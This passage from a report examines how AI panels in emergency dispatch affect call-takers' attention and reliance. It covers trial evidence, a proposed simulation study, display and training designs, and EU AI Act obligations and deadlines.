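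In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the median time from the comparison to the ambulance's dispatch was 96 seconds with the mark and 202 seconds without it. The mark may have helped staff make some choices quickly and sensibly, but it may also have cut short discussions in which a nurse would have mentioned something the score left out. The model used the nurses' recorded answers and notes, so a worrying tone of voice could affect the score only if a nurse had written about it.

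The trial is the best evidence from live dispatch on whether staff use a confidence caveat. Staff followed 81.7% of the red marks and 80.3% of the orange ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the colours were informative, as the marked patient was the most ill in 78.5% of situations with a red mark and 67.4% of those with an orange one.

Staff are unlikely to have overlooked this caveat, because it was the colour of the mark itself. They may have misread it, since red on a medical screen usually means urgent rather than confident. Or they may have understood it and decided that an orange mark was still worth following.

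In a later analysis, the researchers estimated that staff would have chosen correctly 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the mark, and 71.8% if they had followed red marks but used their own judgement when the mark was orange. Overruling the software reduced accuracy. Staff chose a different patient from the one marked in about 126 situations, and following the mark every time would have produced about 26 more correct choices.

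The trial didn't test the effect of prominence, because every mark had the same design, with no plainer version for comparison. It also can't show whether a panel makes someone miss a sound on the line, because the dispatchers were choosing between patients whose calls the nurses had already assessed.

### A study that could settle the matter

A trial on live calls would struggle to measure tunnelling, because researchers can't add a cue such as a gasp to a real emergency call and don't know which cues each call contains. Simulated calls solve both problems. A convincing study would use actors or recordings for the callers and divide working call-takers into three groups: one with no AI panel, one with a plain panel and one with a prominent panel. The two panels would show the same words at the same moments, and their output would differ only in size, colour and movement.

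Each call-taker would handle a series of calls. The panel would show a correct label on most calls, so that call-takers had reason to trust it, and a wrong label or none on a few. Some calls would contain familiar cues, such as gasping or a hesitant "yes, well", which could recur. One call near the end would contain something the call-taker had no reason to expect, such as a second person in the background asking for help.

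Eye-tracking would show where the call-taker was looking when each cue occurred. On selected calls, the researchers would also stop the simulation shortly after the cue and ask what she had heard. Afterwards, they would replay the recording to check that she could hear the cue when listening for it. Together, these measures would help separate explanations that look the same in a dispatch log.

| Result with the prominent panel, compared with the plain one | Likely explanation |
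|---|---|
| Longer looks at the panel, and more cues that call-takers can't report | Attention tunnelling |
| Call-takers report the gasping but still enter "Fall" more often | Automation bias |
| Longer looks at the panel, but no more missed cues | A compelling display that did no measurable harm |
| Few looks at the panel, and more correct alerts without a response | Distrust or alert fatigue |

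During the same pauses, researchers could run the recall test suggested earlier for the confidence percentage. They would also check whether call-takers asked more follow-up questions when the percentage was low. If call-takers with the prominent panel remembered the number less often than the other group, the panel's design would be drawing attention away from the caveat. If both groups remembered it equally well but neither asked more questions when it was low, the problem would be how people weigh the number.

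The unexpected event sets the size of the study, because it works only once per person. Suppose the prominent panel made call-takers miss as much as the synthetic-vision display did pilots, with 52% missing the event instead of 28%. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.52, p₂ is 0.28 and p̄ is their average, 0.40. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Putting in the numbers:

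n = [1.96 × √0.48 + 0.84 × √0.4512]² ÷ 0.24² ≈ 3.70 ÷ 0.0576 ≈ 64.2

Rounding up gives 65 people per group, or 195 for all three. Copenhagen's entire staff of dispatchers would fill only one group, so several centres would have to take part. Testing the unexpected event with correct, wrong and absent labels on both panels would take six groups and 390 people. The trial would need fewer people if everyone saw a wrong label on that call and the recurring cues were used to study correct and absent labels.

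To detect a smaller effect, such as the prominent panel raising the miss rate from 28% to 38%, the study would need about 346 people per group. That increase would still be harmful on emergency calls, so a study with 65 people per group that found no significant difference wouldn't show that the panel was safe.

Call-takers in a simulation know that someone is testing them and that nobody will die. They probably listen more carefully than on an ordinary night shift, so a simulation could understate the panel's effect. A later trial on live calls could randomise how prominent an alert is without withholding it from anyone. It would need to keep calls with false alerts in the analysis and review a sample of calls with no alert. The reviewers would listen for missed cues without knowing which panel the call-taker had seen.

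## Display designs, training and rules meant to prevent tunnelling

Neither of the two randomised trials in live dispatch compared a prominent AI panel with a plainer one. Designers trying to prevent attention tunnelling therefore have to rely mostly on evidence from cockpits, simulated command centres and the laboratory. The table lists six designs they could try.

| Design | Step it acts on | What would happen in the invented call |
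|---|---|---|
| Salience matched to importance and certainty | What draws the eyes | "Fall" appears in small plain type, and only life-threatening alerts get colour |
| Caveat inside the label | Whether the call-taker reads the caveat | The label says "Possible fall" |
| Delayed label | Anchoring | No label appears until she has entered a first category |
| Check question | Early closure | The form accepts "Fall" only after she has entered an answer about breathing |
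| Second explanation | Early closure | The panel adds "Or cardiac arrest?" |
| Sound or touch | Noticing an alert while busy | A wristband vibrates if the software suspects cardiac arrest |

### Reserving prominence for what matters

A large, bright output is worth the attention it takes if it is likely to change what the call-taker does. One rough way to rank outputs is

priority = chance that the output is right and new to the call-taker × harm avoided if she acts on it

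Suppose that "Fall" is correct and new to the call-taker on 2% of calls, because the caller has usually said it already, and that acting on it avoids one unit of harm. Multiplying the two gives a priority of 0.02. In Copenhagen, the cardiac arrest alert was right about 3.4% of the time on calls where it could have made a difference. If acting on a correct alert avoids 100 units of harm, its priority is 3.4, or 170 times as high. The units are invented, but the example shows why designers shouldn't base an alert's prominence on certainty alone, since a confident "Fall" would then stand out more than a doubtful "Cardiac arrest".

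Certainty is more useful for grading alerts about the same danger. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes likelihood alarms, which indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, they are better than on/off alarms at helping people decide whether to interrupt what they are doing.

Marking fewer things can also help. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes an experiment by Frame and colleagues in which people had to identify the essential elements of military scenes. People did better with a tool that marked only the most relevant items, including less obvious ones such as gas canisters, than with one that marked every person and vehicle. However, the better tool marked the right items, and choosing those is the hard part on a live call.

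Airbus aircraft suppress non-critical alarms during take-off and landing, as Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022) note in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*. An AI panel could similarly show only alerts about life-threatening conditions until the call-taker has the address and knows whether the patient is breathing. However, the software will sometimes misclassify a serious alert as minor, and the call-taker can't correct the mistake because the alert is hidden.

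### Building the caveat into the label

A call-taker has to look twice if the caveat is on its own line. If the label reads "Possible fall", they can take in the prediction and the caveat in one glance. The theory of object-based attention also supports keeping the two together.

People can pick up a simple distinction from colour. In one simulator study that Sarter summarises, coloured signals appeared at the edge of instructor pilots' vision when an automated system changed status, and the colour showed which of two changes had occurred. The pilots misidentified only one of 576 changes, although they failed to notice a considerable number.

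However, call-takers who notice a caveat may still not act on it. In the Swedish trial, staff followed high-confidence and low-confidence marks about equally often. Wording such as "possible" is also vague, since it could mean 20% or 90%. If it appeared on nearly every label, call-takers would probably stop treating it as a warning, so it may work best only on labels that are less reliable than usual.

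### Showing the label later

Hiding the AI's label until the call-taker has chosen her own category should reduce anchoring, but the evidence is indirect. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI's predictions still swayed pathologists even though they had already made their own estimates. However, they had made those estimates two weeks earlier and could have forgotten them, whereas a call-taker would see the label seconds after choosing a category.

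A milder version would show a small dot when a suggestion is ready and let the call-taker decide when to open it. Sarter describes a 1999 study by McFarlane that compared several ways of interrupting people. People were most accurate on continuous tasks when they could negotiate the timing, but they risked responding too late. When interrupted immediately, they responded promptly but made more errors in the task they had been doing.

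The harm from a delay depends on the label. *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) and Corti, puts the drop in survival at about 10% for every minute without treatment. Holding back "Fall" for 30 seconds would do almost no harm, but a 30-second delay in treating a cardiac arrest could reduce the chance of survival by around 5%. A panel could delay routine labels and show cardiac arrest alerts at once.

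### Asking a check question or showing a second explanation

A check question makes the call-taker test the label before accepting it. In the earlier example, asking about breathing on every call labelled "Fall" took about 19 minutes of call time for each extra cardiac arrest found. Neither live trial tested a compulsory check question.

The main risk is that call-takers will answer the question without thinking, much as some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study opened the right readings but still followed a wrong diagnosis. Making call-takers enter the caller's own description, such as "snoring" or "gasping", might prevent this but would mean more typing.

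A second explanation on the panel would give the call-taker another possibility to test. Designers would have to choose it by danger as well as probability. If the software gives a fall 78%, a faint 15% and cardiac arrest 2%, a panel that lists the two most likely categories would show "Fall" and "Faint", and the call-taker might still not think of cardiac arrest.

Showing an alternative such as "Or cardiac arrest?" beside the AI's label gives call-takers more to read and makes them doubt the label more. That doubt could extend to correct labels, as it did when Cohen and colleagues showed people the AI's probabilities. If the same question appeared beside every fall, call-takers could also learn to skip it.

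### Using sound or touch for urgent alerts

Sound and touch can alert someone who is looking elsewhere. In another simulator study that Sarter summarises, instructor pilots wore small devices on the wrist that vibrated when an automated system changed. They noticed nearly all of the changes, even when their workload was high, and the vibrations didn't make them worse at staying on course or noticing other events, such as traffic. Vibrations on the inner and outer wrist signalled different kinds of change, and pilots misinterpreted only seven of 168 signals.

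Touch signals probably suit call-taking better than sounds, because a beep in the headset could cover a whispered word. But touch signals can't convey much. A vibration might prompt the call-taker to look at the panel, and she would then have to read the alert while the caller was talking. Jei and colleagues also cite studies in which people misunderstood the location or meaning of touch signals.

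A call-taker might reasonably wait before looking at the display. Sarter describes a study by Latorella in which people were slower to acknowledge an interruption during a listening task than during a visual one. The proposed explanation is that sounds don't last, whereas something on a screen will still be there later. This delay could be harmful if the alert is urgent, but it would be a good way to protect the call from a routine suggestion.

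A much stronger visual signal is to turn the whole screen red. In their review, Hinss and colleagues describe a simulated air traffic control task that did this when two aircraft were at risk of colliding. The red screen increased the detection rate, and people did better if they understood what it meant. Hinss and colleagues also warn that false alarms can seriously harm performance. If most alerts were false, as in Copenhagen, a red screen would usually distract call-takers from the caller unnecessarily.

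### Cues that depend on where a person is looking

A display could also show a cue only when the user seems to have missed something. Jei and colleagues tested this with 25 military students, each commanding a simulated mission to protect a convoy. If an eye tracker showed that a participant had not looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display showed a message, changed colour or blinked. Each participant completed one session with these cues and one without, though the researchers had to drop two of the sessions with cues.

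Participants scored significantly higher with the cues on a combined measure of the convoy's condition, mission time and reports of late air strikes, but 88% said they had not noticed them. The researchers suggest that the cues may have influenced participants' decisions without being consciously noticed. Participants may instead have read the messages but not thought of them as a special feature, since one described seeing that a drone was lost and moving others to replace it.

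The improvement appeared only in participants who did the session without cues first. The others scored about the same in both sessions. Practice can explain this difference even if the cues helped everyone. Suppose the cues add *C* points and practice adds *L* points to the second session:

advantage of the cued session when it came second = C + L

advantage of the cued session when it came first = C − L

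If the second result is close to zero, the cues and the practice helped by about the same amount. This assumes that practice helps equally in either order, which a study this small can't establish. The cues did not significantly change how soon participants made their first decision after an interruption.

In a follow-up study, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), 35 participants did one session with only visual cues and another with the same cues plus a beep and a spoken message. There was no session without cues. After adjustment for their gaze patterns, participants scored about nine points out of 100 higher with sound, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = .049).

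With sound, participants noticed 64.3% of major events before any cue appeared, compared with 45.8% without it. The researchers call this faster detection, although the figures measure how often people noticed events, not how quickly. The sound had not yet played, so it can't have pointed to these events, but it may have made participants more alert in general.

Better noticing doesn't seem to have led to faster decisions. The system also cued participants who saw an event but didn't act promptly, and it gave cues about equally often in both sessions. Jei and colleagues conclude that such tools should also recommend what to do. On an AI panel, such recommendations would bring back the risk of anchoring.

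These results may not carry over to call-taking. The participants' main job was to watch screens, so directing their eyes to another part of the screen was useful. A call-taker may need to stop looking and listen, and an eye tracker can't detect whether she is listening, because she might hear gasping while reading the transcript or miss it while looking away. A spoken cue would also compete with the caller's words.

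The simulation software also had a complete record of every event. Call software can detect that a call-taker has missed a gasp only if it can detect the gasp itself, and then it could alert her to the gasp directly.

Hinss and colleagues mention a more drastic proposal, untested at the time, to hide a cockpit display briefly if the pilot looks at it for too long. This would interrupt tunnelling directly, but hiding an AI panel could remove an address while the call-taker was copying it.

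### Training with wrong outputs

The most promising training lets people experience the AI being wrong. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. The experiment doesn't show whether seeing one failure would keep someone careful through months of mostly correct labels. Telling people that the AI's marks can be wrong has had much weaker effects.

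Ordinary work might not reinforce the lesson often enough. Suppose again that 22 of every 1,000 calls labelled "Fall" involve a cardiac arrest. A call-taker who sees ten of these labels a week would get such a call about once every four and a half weeks. If the rate were only five in 1,000, she would get one about every 20 weeks. She might also never learn what happened to the patient.

One simulated call a month with a wrong label on the AI display would give a call-taker regular practice, and a trainer could replay the patient's gasping if she missed it. The drawbacks are time away from the phones and the risk of teaching her to distrust correct labels. A centre could include some correct cardiac arrest alerts to check for that distrust, then repeat the test after six months without practice to see whether the training lasts.

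Training might also change how people look at their screens. In the follow-up with sound, participants who repeated the same long sequences of glances scored lower. Jei and colleagues recommend teaching commanders to scan their displays quickly and strategically. Nobody had trained the participants to do this, though, so struggling with the task could have caused the repeated glances.

### How quiet the panel should be

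A quieter panel may reduce tunnelling, but it makes a correct alert easier to miss. Which risk is greater depends on the output. Consider 1,000 cardiac arrest alerts on calls that aren't already getting the full cardiac arrest response. About 34 would be correct, by the estimate from Copenhagen. Suppose a bolder design leads call-takers to act on 70% of those correct alerts instead of 50%, which adds about seven recognised arrests. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 calls contain some other serious caller cue, and the bolder design raises the chance of missing it from 20% to 25%. That adds one missed cue, so the bolder design looks worthwhile.

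For 1,000 "Fall" labels, however, making the label bolder would do more harm than good. Call-takers usually know about the fall already, so they would gain almost nothing. If 22 of those calls were actually cardiac arrests, the same five-point increase in missed cues would mean about one more missed arrest. Most of these figures are invented, but they support giving the two outputs different designs.

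The alert threshold involves a similar trade-off. EENA and Corti tested software on past calls from Lombardy, Italy. It detected 3.9 percentage points more of the cardiac arrests than call-takers had, but its false-positive rate was 3.49%, against 0.53% for call-takers. The developers had aimed for the highest sensitivity with an acceptable false-positive rate. A bold display suits a threshold that produces few false alerts, so a centre that lowers the threshold should also reconsider the display.

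### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems for evaluating or classifying emergency calls, or for dispatching and prioritising emergency services, as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count software as high-risk if it helps a call-taker classify a call by checking it for signs of a life-threatening emergency, but not if it only transcribes the call and identifies keywords, because it then doesn't evaluate or classify the call. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

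This distinction is a poor guide to the risk of tunnelling. A live transcript can take much more reading than a one-word label, yet under the draft, the high-risk rules would not apply to a product that shows only a transcript and keywords.

*Article 14* of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias. A panel could help to meet the requirement on limitations by stating, for example, that the software doesn't analyse background sounds. But the clause on automation bias doesn't set a size or position for a confidence caveat, and it doesn't cover a call-taker who distrusts the panel but misses a gasp while reading it.

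*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses on providers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a dispatch centre, the context could include a long queue or a badly placed monitor, and the software's maker may not control either one.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet in December 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The main dates are now:

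- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, including emergency calls.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. This could include a cardiac arrest alert that counts as a medical device.
- **2 August 2030** for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using when the rules began to apply. Until then, according to Modulos, an AI governance company, these systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

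The first two dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to show companies how to comply, which covers quality management. The rest were still in development.

### What emergency-number bodies advise

The professional guidance is even less specific about displays. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024) says high-risk systems will need human oversight through "human-machine interfaces", but doesn't describe a suitable interface. It also lists a duty to monitor systems for adverse effects and unexpected behaviour while they are in use. This monitoring could help reveal tunnelling if centres replayed a sample of calls, including calls with no alert, and listened for missed caller cues.

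In the United States, APCO International, an association for public safety communications staff, has listed a sponsored webinar on AI support during live 911 calls. According to the listing, live transcripts often don't give call-takers what they need, and the webinar will offer advice on supporting them "without adding screens or steps". One speaker is the chief executive of Aurelian, an AI company, and two work for Snohomish County 911. Neither the webinar nor NENA's survey of AI use is a standard.

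Avoiding extra screens fits the evidence that reading can interfere with listening. Avoiding extra steps is harder if a check question is compulsory, unless the panel uses the protocol's existing question about breathing.
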